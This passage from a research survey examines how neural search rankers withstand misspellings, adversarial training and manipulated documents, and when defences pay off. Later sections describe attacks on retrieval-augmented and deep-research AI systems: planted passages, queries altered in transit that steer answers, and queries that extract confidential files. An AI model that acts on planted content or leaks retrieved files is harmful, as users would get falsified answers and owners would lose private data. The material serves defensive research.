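The type of model may matter as much. A dense retriever uses the same vector for a passage whatever the query, so a vector near the centre of a topic helps the passage rank for all the queries around it. A cross-encoder processes the passage together with each query, so its score can change with small differences in wording. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their best edits moved a document into the cross-encoder's top ten only 6.5% of the time. But their attacker could insert only five words and had no access to the model, so the low figure isn't necessarily due to the cross-encoder.

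Many search systems use a cross-encoder to rerank what a dense retriever finds. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that when they planted ten passages per concept, at least one appeared in the first 100 results for nearly all held-out queries on all nine retrievers. Planted passages would therefore usually reach a reranker that scores 100 candidates. If the reranker then put one in the first ten for a tenth of those queries, exposure within the concept would be about 10%, compared with 61% for the median retriever alone. The real proportion is unknown because none of these experiments passed the optimised passages through a cross-encoder.

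## Whether robustness training helps on real queries

If generated typos resemble the errors people make, a ranking model trained on them should improve about as much on people's errors as on generated ones. DL-Typo, the set of 60 misspelt AOL queries with corrections, can test this directly. An improvement would not prove that the training typos were realistic, though, because training can also help by making the model less sensitive to changes of any kind.

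### Adding generated typos to the training data

A dense retriever learns from queries that each come with a relevant passage *p⁺* and several irrelevant passages *p⁻*. With *s(q,p)* for the similarity between the vectors of query and passage, the usual training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(q)=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{p^-}\exp\bigl[s(q,p^-)-s(q,p^+)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Suppose the relevant passage scores 2 and two irrelevant ones score 1 and 0. The expression in the outer brackets is then 1.50 and its logarithm, the loss, is 0.41. If a typo lowers the relevant passage's score to 1, the expression rises to 2.37 and the loss to 0.86. Training on correctly spelt queries alone doesn't penalise this drop in score, because the misspelt query isn't in the training data.

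Data augmentation supplies the misspelt version. In the form that Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas used, the training program tosses a fair coin for each query. On heads the model gets the original query *q*, and on tails a misspelt copy *q′* with the same relevant passage. The average loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aug}}=\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(q)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(q')$$

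Their generator alters each word with a probability of 0.2, using random character edits, neighbouring-key substitutions or a dictionary of common misspellings. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022), which deals with spoken questions, describes training on noisy copies as standard practice for making neural models more robust.

### Pulling a query and its misspelling together

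Augmentation teaches the model that *q′* should find *p⁺*, but it doesn't directly tell the model that *q* and *q′* mean the same thing. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas added a loss that does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pull}}=\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{q^-}\exp\bigl[s(q,q^-)-s(q,q')\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Here *q⁻* stands for other, unrelated queries. The loss is small when the vector of *q* is much closer to the vector of its misspelling than to the vectors of the other queries. If the loss depended only on closeness to the misspelling, the model could minimize it by giving every query the same vector. The full method sums the ranking loss for *q*, the ranking loss for *q′* and the pull loss with equal weights.

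Zhuang and Zuccon's self-teaching aligns the scores instead of the vectors. The model turns its scores for each query into a probability distribution over passages, and the loss penalises differences between the misspelt query's distribution and the correct query's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Tasawong and colleagues extended this to dual self-teaching, which also ranks queries for each passage. This is meant to keep a misspelt query away from unrelated queries as well as close to its own correction. During this step they hold the correct query's scores fixed, so that the misspelt query's scores move towards them and not the reverse.

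### How much of the gain carries over

Tasawong and colleagues retrained all these methods with the same settings and tested them on both kinds of error. For each method, the share of the original loss that training recovers is

$$\text{recovered}=\frac{M_{\text{trained}}(\text{typo})-M_{\text{plain}}(\text{typo})}{M_{\text{plain}}(\text{correct})-M_{\text{plain}}(\text{typo})}$$

where *M* is the quality measure and "plain" means training without typos. The table below gives mean reciprocal rank over the first ten results for 6,980 MS MARCO queries with synthetic typos, and nDCG@10 for DL-Typo. The recovered shares are calculated from the published scores.

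| Model and training | Synthetic typos | Recovered | Real misspellings | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain | 0.143 | | 0.276 | |
| BERT, augmentation | 0.227 | 45% | 0.398 | 30% |
| BERT, augmentation and pull loss | 0.234 | 48% | 0.387 | 27% |
| BERT, self-teaching | 0.237 | 50% | 0.392 | 29% |
| BERT, dual self-teaching | 0.260 | 62% | 0.432 | 38% |
| CharacterBERT, plain | 0.162 | | 0.268 | |
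| CharacterBERT, augmentation | 0.258 | 60% | 0.414 | 39% |
| CharacterBERT, augmentation and pull loss | 0.263 | 64% | 0.466 | 53% |
| CharacterBERT, self-teaching | 0.274 | 70% | 0.469 | 54% |
| CharacterBERT, dual self-teaching | 0.288 | 79% | 0.529 | 70% |

Every method helps on real misspellings, but by less than on synthetic ones. Roughly half or more of the synthetic gain carries over, and more of it does for CharacterBERT, which takes characters as input, than for BERT. The share recovered on real errors is 56–67% of the share recovered on synthetic errors for BERT, and 64–88% for CharacterBERT. These figures use a different measure for each benchmark. With reciprocal rank on both, the ratio falls to 43–50% for BERT and rises to 73–101% for CharacterBERT.

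These percentages are rough because DL-Typo is small. If the gain from augmentation has a standard deviation of 0.3 across queries, BERT's improvement of 0.122 has a margin of error of about 0.08. The improvement is almost certainly real, but the recovered share could be between about 11% and 49%, so this comparison alone doesn't rule out that the gain on synthetic typos carries over fully to real ones. The sample is also too small to rank methods with similar scores. For BERT, the pull loss and self-teaching both beat plain augmentation on synthetic typos but come out slightly behind it on real misspellings.

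The two researchers who devised the pull loss got similar results in a second experiment, reported in *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning*. A BERT retriever with dual self-teaching recovered 62% of the performance lost on synthetic typos and 36% of that lost on DL-Typo. The pull loss without augmentation recovered 16% and 5%. The paper's new method compares each query with all of its misspelt copies at once, instead of one at a time, by averaging the training loss over the copies. Adding this to dual self-teaching raised the recovery to 63% and 39%.

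### Why real errors gain less

The synthetic tests favour these methods. Tasawong and colleagues used the same typo generators for training and for the MS MARCO test. DL-Typo contains similar types of character error, but people, not a generator, determined which words were misspelt and how.

Much of the gap may come from which words users misspell. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested their combined method, augmentation with the pull loss, on typos in different positions. It recovered 59% of the lost performance when the typos fell on random words, 47% when they fell only on words other than stop words, and 40% when they fell on phrases, mostly names, that also occur in the relevant passage. All these typos are synthetic, but the 40% figure is close to the results on real misspellings.

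The same study found that performance drops sharply as the misspelt word becomes rarer in the training queries. Training includes many misspelt copies of a common word because it appears in many queries, but may include no misspelling of a particular drug or small town. Generating more typos per query does not fix this. When Tasawong and colleagues increased the number of misspelt copies from 1 to 20, the score on synthetic typos rose only from 0.251 to 0.260. Increasing the number to 60 brought no further improvement, while training time grew from 23 hours to 39.

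The model does learn to do more than ignore misspelt words. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas compared it with a system that deletes every misspelt word before searching. Deletion did nearly as well when the word was unimportant, but much worse when the word carried most of the query's meaning. BERT's tokenizer leaves some useful fragments of misspelt words intact. For example, "robustnessd" still begins with the pieces for "robustness".

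### Adversarial training on embeddings

Typo training uses random errors. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, instead looks for a change that harms the model. It doesn't edit the text at all, but changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its input. The training program computes the ranking loss for an input with embedding *x* and then works out, for each number in *x*, whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss. It moves every number by the same small amount *ε* in the harmful direction:

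$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x)\bigr)$$

Finally, the program computes the loss again on the altered embedding and updates the model to reduce both losses. A common form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FGSM}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(x+\delta)$$

where *α* sets the weight of the altered input.

*Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018) explains why tiny changes to an input can matter so much. Neural networks are close to linear in many places, so changing the input by *η* changes an internal value by about *w·η*, where *w* is a list of weights. If an embedding has 768 numbers, each weight has size 0.5, and each number changes by *ε* = 0.01, the internal value moves by 768 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 3.84 when every change pushes it in the same direction. When the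 directions are random, the changes mostly cancel out and the value typically moves by about 0.14.

In image search, the altered input is still an image. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026), for instance, uses FGSM to produce test images. In text search, the altered embedding usually lies between the embeddings of real words and matches no query that anyone could type, so it has zero probability under the distribution of user queries.

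FGSM training can still help with real text. Lupart and Clinchant (2023) applied it to dense retrievers and to sparse ones, which represent a text by weights on individual vocabulary words. They tested retrievers trained with and without distillation, in which a retriever learns to imitate a stronger model's scores. They report that FGSM improved several retrievers' results on familiar data, unfamiliar data and queries with typos. The gain on familiar data is notable because a defence often reduces ordinary performance somewhat.

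A plausible explanation for the benefit of adversarial training on real queries is that it makes scores change more smoothly with the input, which helps the model generalise. Whatever the mechanism, the benefit is not evidence that adversarial examples overlap with real queries, because training inputs can be useful without resembling anything users do.

### Side effects on other variations

Hagen and colleagues conclude that concentrating on one kind of query variation may make a model worse on others. They base this on comparing SBERT, a retriever with no special typo training, with CharacterBERT, a retriever trained on typos by self-teaching. The table shows each model's mean loss in nDCG@10, calculated from the scores Hagen and colleagues published.

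| Variation | SBERT, TREC-DL-2019 | CharacterBERT, TREC-DL-2019 | SBERT, ANTIQUE | CharacterBERT, ANTIQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| Question to keywords | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| Word order | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.033 |

Hagen and colleagues describe CharacterBERT as slightly less robust to every variation except misspellings, based on how the losses are distributed across queries. Its average results on ANTIQUE are also worse for these variations, but only by 0.008 to 0.020. On TREC-DL-2019, its average is worse for word order but better for paraphrases. The two models also differ in size, tokenizer and training procedure, so even a consistent difference would not show that typo training was the cause. Showing that would require training the same model with and without typos and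 testing both versions on all four kinds of variation.

They also ran a fine-tuning experiment to test whether training on a mixture of variations helps. They applied three typo generators, word swaps and stop-word deletion to the queries in TREC-DL-2019's training set, which produced about 2.4 million variations. They fine-tuned CharacterBERT on these. For E5-Mistral, they trained only a prefix that replaces the model's usual instruction. The next table gives nDCG@10 on ANTIQUE, averaged within each category.

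| Query | CharacterBERT before | After | E5-Mistral before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.410 | 0.410 |
| Misspelling | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.373 | 0.377 |
| Question to keywords | 0.230 | 0.235 | 0.335 | 0.345 |
| Word order | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.258 | 0.245 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

On average, the extra training hardly improved anything. CharacterBERT's score fell by 0.02 on the original queries and by the same amount on misspellings, which its earlier training had already covered. Word swaps no longer lowered its score, but only because its score on the original queries had fallen to the same level as its score on the swapped ones. A study that reported only the difference between original and altered queries would count this as a gain in robustness.

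Hagen and colleagues found that individual results varied less with wording after the extra training, mainly for word order and paraphrases, but the rankings did not become more relevant. Performance on paraphrases, which the training mixture left out, did not fall more than performance on the original queries. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that training on some variations harms performance on the rest.

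### The price on correctly spelt queries

Most users spell their queries correctly, so a small loss on correct queries can outweigh a large gain on misspelt ones. Let *m* be the share of misspelt queries, *g* the gain on them and *c* the loss on the others. Training improves the average only if

$$m\,g>(1-m)\,c$$

When one query in ten contains an error, losing one point on correct queries cancels a gain of nine points on misspelt ones. If a spelling corrector leaves errors in only 2% of queries, the same loss cancels a gain of 49 points.

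In Tasawong and colleagues' experiment, augmentation slightly raised BERT's score on correctly spelt MS MARCO queries, from 0.331 to 0.334, and dual self-teaching raised it to 0.336. In the multi-positive study, the pull loss on its own raised the score on misspelt queries by 0.030 but lowered it on correct ones from 0.331 to 0.321. If 10% of queries contained a typo, the average score would fall by 0.006, and it would rise only if more than a quarter did. In the earlier study by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, however, the pull loss slightly improved results on correct queries, so the drop probably depends on the training settings and may be avoidable.

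### Larger models and spelling correctors

Scale may now provide much of the robustness to typos that typo training was designed to provide. E5-Mistral, which had no special typo training, lost about the same share of its score to misspellings as the typo-trained CharacterBERT on both ANTIQUE and TREC-DL-2019. Hagen and colleagues also tried instructing E5-Mistral to fix typos, but this did not help. On a typo test set from Zhuang and Zuccon, the loss was 0.050 with the usual instruction and 0.056 with the added request.

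The results in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, which tested newer models, are consistent with this. On MS MARCO, misspellings reduced nDCG@10 by at most 12% for the three general-purpose retrievers built on language models. On the same dataset, Tasawong and colleagues' best BERT retriever lost 23% of its reciprocal rank and their best CharacterBERT retriever lost 13%. The measures and typo generators differ, and the large models' training text may have contained many misspellings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Typo training could still be worthwhile for the retrievers that specialise in reasoning, which were much more sensitive to typos, and for small models that have to run with little compute.

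A separate spelling corrector is another alternative. *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-training For Robust Dense Retrieval* reports that retrievers fine-tuned on typos perform worse than pipelines with a state-of-the-art spelling checker. It proposes introducing misspellings earlier, during the language model's pre-training.

The DL-Typo scores show how good a corrector would have to be. If it repairs a share *r* of the queries and leaves the rest alone, the expected score of Tasawong and colleagues' plain BERT retriever is

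$$0.276+0.406\,r$$

assuming that it is no better at repairing the queries that matter least. It would match the best typo-trained BERT retriever at an *r* of 38% and the best CharacterBERT retriever at 62%. A corrector can also do harm by changing a correct but unusual name, and that cost falls on the much larger group of correctly spelt queries. The two approaches can work together, with the retriever handling the errors that the corrector misses.

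### Training against manipulated documents

For document-side attacks, perturbation-invariant adversarial training makes the trade-off explicit. Consider a query with one relevant and one irrelevant document. The model makes a natural error if it ranks the irrelevant document higher when nobody has changed anything. It makes a boundary error if it ranks the pair correctly, but some permitted edit would reverse the order. The two cases can't occur together, so the total error under attack is their sum:

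$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}}$$

Reducing the boundary part directly would require a search through every permitted edit. The method instead penalises changes in the model's output, which give an upper limit on the boundary error and are easier to optimise. In simplified form, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}\bigl(f(q,D)\bigr)+\lambda\,\Delta\bigl(f(q,D),f(q,D')\bigr)$$

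*D* is the original list of documents, *D′* is the list after an attack, and *Δ* measures how far the model's output *f* moves between them. The weight *λ* sets how much training favors stability over ranking accuracy. When *λ* is zero, the method is ordinary training. When *λ* is very large, the model can do best by giving every document the same score, which makes it immune to edits but useless for ranking.

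The method's developers report a better compromise between effectiveness and robustness than earlier defences. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how often manipulated documents turn up. In a hypothetical example, a defence raises the natural error from 20% to 22% and cuts the boundary error from 15% to 6%, so the total error under attack falls from 35% to 28%. But if only a share *a* of the pairs includes a manipulated document, the error changes from 0.20 + 0.15*a* to 0.22 + 0.06*a*, and the defence lowers it only when *a* is above about 22%.

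Few search systems are likely to face manipulation on that scale across all their queries, although it might occur for queries on a commercially valuable topic. An operator may still prefer the defence when manipulation is rarer, because a result that promotes a fraudulent pharmacy does more damage than a slightly worse ordering of honest pages. The operator would then need to weight the two kinds of error separately, which a single robustness score doesn't do.

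## What a robustness result means in practice

A robustness score counts all failures equally, so it gives the operator of a search system little help in deciding which to fix first. A user who mistypes "recipe" and has to search again loses a few seconds, but one who mistypes the name of a medicine and misses a warning may be harmed. To compare the two failures, the operator has to estimate how often each happens in the complete system and judge how much harm it does. Deliberate attacks need a separate calculation because attackers weigh what they could gain against the effort and expense.

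### Expected harm from ordinary use

Let *c(q)* be the cost of one failed search for query *q*, in any unit that allows comparison. Let *F_sys(q)* be the probability that the complete system fails on *q*, counting spelling correction and everything else between the search box and the results page. The expected harm per search is then

$$H=\sum_q p(q)\,F_{\text{sys}}(q)\,c(q)$$

If every failure counts as 1 and the ranking model is the whole system, *H* is the average failure rate. The following example uses invented numbers for two kinds of misspelling.

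| | Typo in an everyday word | Misspelt drug name in a question about combining medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per million searches | 50,000 | 10 |
| Share repaired before ranking | 90% | 50% |
| Ranking model's failure rate on the rest | 20% | 60% |
| Failures per million searches | 1,000 | 3 |
| Harm if a failure costs 1 and 100 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Harm if a failure costs 1 and 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

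The everyday typo does more total harm unless a failed drug search is more than about 333 times as harmful as a failed everyday search. Testing the ranking model alone would give only the 20% and 60% figures, which are not enough to determine which failure does more harm overall.

Changes elsewhere in the search system can also alter which failures deserve attention first. If a better spelling corrector repairs 98% of the everyday typos, only 200 failures per million remain, and the drug searches come first if each of their failures is more than 67 times as harmful as a typo failure. They would therefore come first at a ratio of 100, although neither the ranking model nor the users have changed.

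The harm from a missed warning is hard to estimate, but the operator may only need to know whether it is above or below the threshold. If retyping a query takes five seconds, the threshold is 333 times that, or about 28 minutes of lost time. A missed warning that puts someone in hospital is far worse than losing 28 minutes, but most missed warnings probably do no harm, because the person asks a pharmacist or takes a safe combination anyway. The operator therefore needs to compare the threshold with the average harm across all missed warnings.

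The harm also depends on whether the user notices the failure. A user who gets a page of obvious nonsense will search again, but one who gets a plausible page without the one important document will not, even though nDCG@10 can be equally low for both pages. Wang and colleagues point out that in online shops, some failures affect more than a single search. A shop's ranking model learns from what customers do, so a poor list can lead customers to poor choices, which then bias the next version of the model.

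### What reaches the ranking model

Wang and colleagues argue that commercial search systems are generally more robust than ranking models on their own, because query completion, rewriting and search filters can prevent failures caused by altered characters. They base this on earlier research and did not measure the effect themselves. Despite any such protection, the shop they studied returned inconsistent results when word order or punctuation changed.

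The possible protection comes in stages. Query completion prevents some errors because the user picks a suggestion before finishing the word. Spelling correction repairs some of the errors that remain, and rewriting may replace others. If *m* is the share of queries that would otherwise contain an error, and the three stages remove shares *a₁*, *a₂* and *a₃* of the errors that reach them, the share that arrives at the ranking model with an error is

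$$m\,(1-a_1)(1-a_2)(1-a_3)$$

With an error rate of 10% and hypothetical shares of 30%, 80% and 10%, this comes to 1.3%. An operator can measure the shares for correction and rewriting by recording each query before and after each stage. To measure the effect of completion, the operator needs to run an experiment in which some users see no suggestions, because errors that suggestions prevent never appear in the log.

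Multiplying this remaining share by the failure rate from a benchmark can give the wrong failure count, because the errors that get through the corrector are not typical. Suppose that 80 of every 100 typos fall on everyday words and 20 on names, with the same repair and failure rates as in the table above. Without a corrector, the ranking model fails on 16 of the first group and 12 of the second, or 28% overall. With the corrector, 8 everyday typos and 10 misspelt names get through. Applying the 28% rate to these 18 errors predicts about 5 failures, but the actual number is 7.6, because names now make up more than half of the errors and the model fails on them more often. A corrector therefore reduces failures by a smaller proportion than it reduces errors whenever both components perform worst on the same words.

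Some safeguards make failures less harmful rather than less likely. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, give the example of a voice assistant that tells its owner whenever it receives a command, so that a hidden command does not go unnoticed. Similarly, a search page can display the query it actually used, with a link back to what the user typed. The ranking model remains just as fragile, but the user can recover with one click.

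### People who gain from a harmful query

Ordinary users gain nothing by spoiling their own results, and some research on attacks excludes harmful queries. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against planted documents, assumes that all queries are clean. A few people do gain from unusual queries, but a bad ranking is usually not their goal.

An attacker can learn how a ranking model behaves by querying it. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure in their tutorial. The attacker submits many queries, treats the top results as relevant and the lower ones as irrelevant, and trains a substitute model on these examples. The substitute then helps the attacker prepare manipulated documents. In the MS MARCO results they present, one attack on a reranker succeeded 94.4% of the time with full access to the model and 91.4% with only its output. For an attack on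 first-stage retrieval, the rates were 71.1% and 69.9%. Keeping the model secret is thus a weak defence if the attacker can query it freely. The queries themselves can be ordinary, but their number makes them detectable. Limiting automated searches therefore gives some protection against this querying, while training the model on typos would give none.

Queries can also be used to extract private information, since the collection behind a retrieval-augmented generation system may hold confidential files. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that use queries to find out whether a particular document is in the collection or to make the system repeat what it retrieved. It cites a demonstration in which a workflow in Microsoft's Copilot for Microsoft 365 exposed content from a confidential document that was supposedly gone. Attackers have an obvious motive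 to send such queries, so it doesn't matter how often ordinary users send them. nDCG@10 does not measure leaks, so a retriever that withstands every typo and paraphrase by that metric could still leak confidential files.

Finally, software may alter a query after the user submits it. *PIDP-Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who controls a browser plugin, a proxy server or another program that passes queries on. The program adds text to every query, and the attacker also plants a few passages in the collection. Together these make the system answer a question of the attacker's choosing, whatever the user asked. The paper reports an average success rate of 98% in its comparison with other attacks. It presents the compromised program as a realistic assumption but does not document a real case.

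How often this attack could occur depends on the share of searches that pass through the compromised program, which could include all of one company's searches but very few of the public's. An attacker who controls a proxy that can rewrite requests can often rewrite the responses too, and would then have no need to plant passages. The attack makes more sense when the compromised component handles queries but has no access to the responses.

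### Reasons to manipulate a document

Anyone who profits from visitors to a page has a reason to improve its rank. Liu and colleagues distinguish search engine optimisation that improves a page within the search engine's rules from the kind that exploits weaknesses in the ranking. The second kind includes repeating keywords, accumulating links and redirecting visitors to a page other than the one they chose. In their example, a hotel's page repeats "best resort" and "Washington" until the sentences are no longer coherent.

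Research attacks usually have to meet a stricter condition than real ones. Liu and colleagues require that people cannot perceive the change to the document, so their formula rewards similarity to the original text. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and did not find a compelling example. Attackers often benefit from being less conspicuous, but they can usually succeed with a visible change or by starting from a different input.

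The owner of a garden shop can completely rewrite a page about watering cans, and visitors who never saw the old version cannot notice the difference. The new page only has to sell watering cans and look respectable enough not to drive people away or attract a penalty. Someone who edits a public encyclopedia is more constrained, because other editors can compare the versions. If a test requires edited pages to stay very similar to the originals, a low attack success rate may therefore understate what a site owner could achieve. Conversely, an attack that fills a page with gibberish may rank well and still be worthless to the owner, because customers who land on the page will leave.

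### What attackers have done to deployed systems

Manipulated web pages are common enough for search engines to filter them on an enormous scale. In 2022, Google discovered more than 40 billion spam pages per day and kept over 99% of visits free of spam, according to figures that Liu and colleagues take from the company's own account. The second figure still allows up to 10,000 visits per million to involve spam, and it probably leaves out any manipulation that the filters did not recognise.

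Liu and colleagues describe traditional spam as easy to detect, but their claim that it poses a limited threat to neural models is doubtful. Ben-Tov and Sharif often got a toxic passage into a dense retriever's top ten just by adding the words of a known query, which is close to the keyword repetition that spammers have long used.

Other tests do find word-matching methods harder to manipulate. The tutorial ranks eight models by how much manipulated documents changed their results in a small collection with 31 queries. DSSM, an early neural model, was the most vulnerable and BM25 the least. Yet Wu and colleagues found DSSM robust to altered queries, so a model that does well on one kind of test can do badly on the other. Kumar and colleagues had a language model insert false claims into relevant passages while keeping the keywords. With BM25, these passages achieved the attacker's goal for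 no queries when up to 20% of the documents were poisoned, and for 1.1% of queries at 30%. However, these rewrites were not optimised against BM25, and the result does not extend to documents that repeat the query's words.

Some of the most detailed evidence on attackers' habits comes from outside search. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined pages that a commercial phishing detector processed in July 2022. The detector used several image classifiers and passed uncertain cases to human analysts. For the 40 most frequently imitated websites, it had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then recorded how each might have confused the detector.

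| Tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicate forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so many pages combined tactics. None of these tactics requires calculating how the model responds to each pixel, and the researchers conclude that attackers relied on low-effort methods that work. They concede that they cannot prove how anyone made a particular page.

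A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If an attacker had successfully optimised a page, the detector would have classified it as harmless with high confidence, and the analysts would never have seen it. So although the study is good evidence that simple tactics are common, it is weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare. The AI Incident Database has a similar limitation, because attacks that nobody detects are not reported. Apruzzese and colleagues searched more than 1,600 of its reports and found 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning".

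Later papers repeat the conclusion without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, cites the earlier paper for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published "real-world" cases, mostly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, the attack would not have served a real attacker's purpose. In others, academics attacked a working system without malice, and it is unclear who else would have a motive to do so.

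*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to this argument. An attacker who cannot or will not compute gradients can try random changes and keep whichever works best. Gradients make the search more efficient, but the weakness exists either way. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with groups of related queries, inserting random query words raised documents nearly as far as inserting optimised ones, which fits this view. To judge whether a vulnerability matters, it is therefore more informative to ask whether attackers could find it with little effort than whether they compute gradients.

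AI systems that search on a user's behalf add another gap between research and deployment. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) surveys work on deep research systems, which run many searches and write a report from the results, and on related search tools. In 55.9% of the works, researchers tested on simulated or offline collections, and in 32.4% on the real web. Of the nine works specifically on deep research systems, four used the real web, but they studied other problems, such as invented references and information leaking through network traffic. None tested a commercial deep research product from the planted document through to the finished report. A success rate from a fixed collection doesn't account for spam filters, competing pages or the agent's later searches. Any of these could lower the rate, though later searches could also raise it by giving a planted page more chances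 to appear.

### When manipulation pays

Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers assess an attack the way an attacker would, by comparing its benefit with its cost. For a manipulated document, let *N* be the number of searches while the document remains in place, *E* its exposure, *v* the value of one appearance and *C* the total cost, including the chance of a penalty. The attack pays if

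$$N\,E\,v>C$$

Suppose a search system handles a million searches a day, each appearance in the results is worth one cent to an attacker, and each attack costs $200. Ben-Tov and Sharif's results imply that an attack on one known query would produce roughly 2 appearances per million searches, while ten passages about vaccines would produce roughly 700. The first attack would earn two cents a day and take 27 years to recover its cost, while the second would earn $7 a day and take 29 days. An attacker who cares about money has to consider how often people submit the targeted queries, as the operator does, so low exposure makes an attack less likely as well as less harmful.

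A single appearance in search results can be very valuable to an attacker. Someone who wants to deceive one bank employee may only need to appear for one query that the employee submits once. Averages over all searches don't usefully measure the risk in such a case.

The number of queries, which papers on attacks often report, is also an incomplete measure of the time and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with 320 queries had two specialists and made its last submission on day 42, while a single person finished with 608 queries on day 12. The team with 9,982 queries had automated the work and probably spent little human effort on it. An attack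 on a search model can likewise take a lot of work even if it needs few queries, or little work even if it needs thousands, provided nothing limits automated searches.

Attackers also compare an attack with its alternatives. Gilmer and colleagues observe that subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it is harder than knocking the sign over, which works every time. Similarly, a shop that wants to appear above its competitors in search results can buy an advertisement. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asks why his company should prioritise defending against adversarial examples when many attacks that are more common already get through. He adds that the optimisation costs criminals little, and that the engineering needed to produce varied attacks without an obvious signature costs more. Language models have since made varied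 text much cheaper to produce, so his point about engineering costs is weaker for documents.

### The dispute over past frequency

Those who dismiss a failure because it has little overlap with real queries have a strong argument about priorities, since ranking models already fail on many unaltered queries. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will fail on a normal input. Many published defences raise the error rate on normal inputs, which makes this attack more likely to succeed. Search users encounter the same failures every day without any attacker. A defence that lowers ranking quality on ordinary queries certainly harms these users, while protecting against inputs they may never encounter.

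Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example that compares an undefended image classifier with one defended by adversarial logit pairing. As with defences for ranking models, the defence reduces overall error only if enough inputs are under attack. The threshold here is 7.1%, which means that the defence removes about 13 points of error under attack for every point it adds on normal inputs. A third classifier was more accurate on normal inputs than the defended one and more robust than the undefended one, but it was not the best choice at any rate of attack.

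The threshold falls when a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary error. If it does 20 times the damage, the threshold drops from 7.1% to 0.4%. So two operators who agree about every measurement can reasonably disagree about the defence because they differ on how much damage an attack does.

The opposing argument is that an input's past frequency is no guide because an attacker chooses the input. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, disagrees with his colleagues on this point in the paper itself. He argues that what matters for security is whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, not what share of possible inputs they make up. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, which computes a harmful change directly from the model, illustrates this. Its outputs are such a small part of all possible inputs that a random input would practically never be one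 of them. Yet most undefended models fail on them with very high probability, and an attacker can produce them at will. Goodfellow also considers it unrealistic to assume that an attacker is always or never present, and wants tests to approximate the conditions of actual use.

In search, whether this argument applies depends on who chooses which part of the input.

| Situation | Who chooses the altered text | Frequency that determines the harm |
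|---|---|---|
| Typing error or unusual wording | The user, without meaning harm | How often users type it |
| Query that extracts private files | The attacker | How often attackers try |
| Query altered in transit | The attacker, through software | Share of searches through that software |
| Manipulated or planted document | The attacker | How often users submit queries that bring it up |

In the first row, nobody is looking for the worst case, and past frequency is the best available guide. In the second and third rows, Goodfellow's argument applies in full. In the last row, it applies to the document but not to the queries. An attacker can write a planted passage tomorrow even if no past copy of the web contains it, but the attack still depends on what users type. Tran and colleagues note that when an attack uses a small set of passages to reach many queries, its success depends on how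 well the attacker's sample of queries represents the target query distribution.

Both sides could therefore learn more from the same measurements. Evidence that attackers change tactics soon after a filter appears would favour Goodfellow's view, since records of past attacks would then go out of date quickly. Gilmer and colleagues explain that the order of moves matters because an attacker who ignores the defender's model produces a stable pattern of inputs that the defender can collect and train on, while one who adapts to each new model does not. Research on search agents has hardly begun to test adaptive attackers. Of the works that *Security of Deep Research Agents* surveys, 14 evaluate a defence, and almost none let the attacker know the defence and optimise against it. Eight of the 14 rely on instructions to the language model or on surface features of the text, and existing attacks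 have bypassed both.

### Adversarial tests as diagnosis

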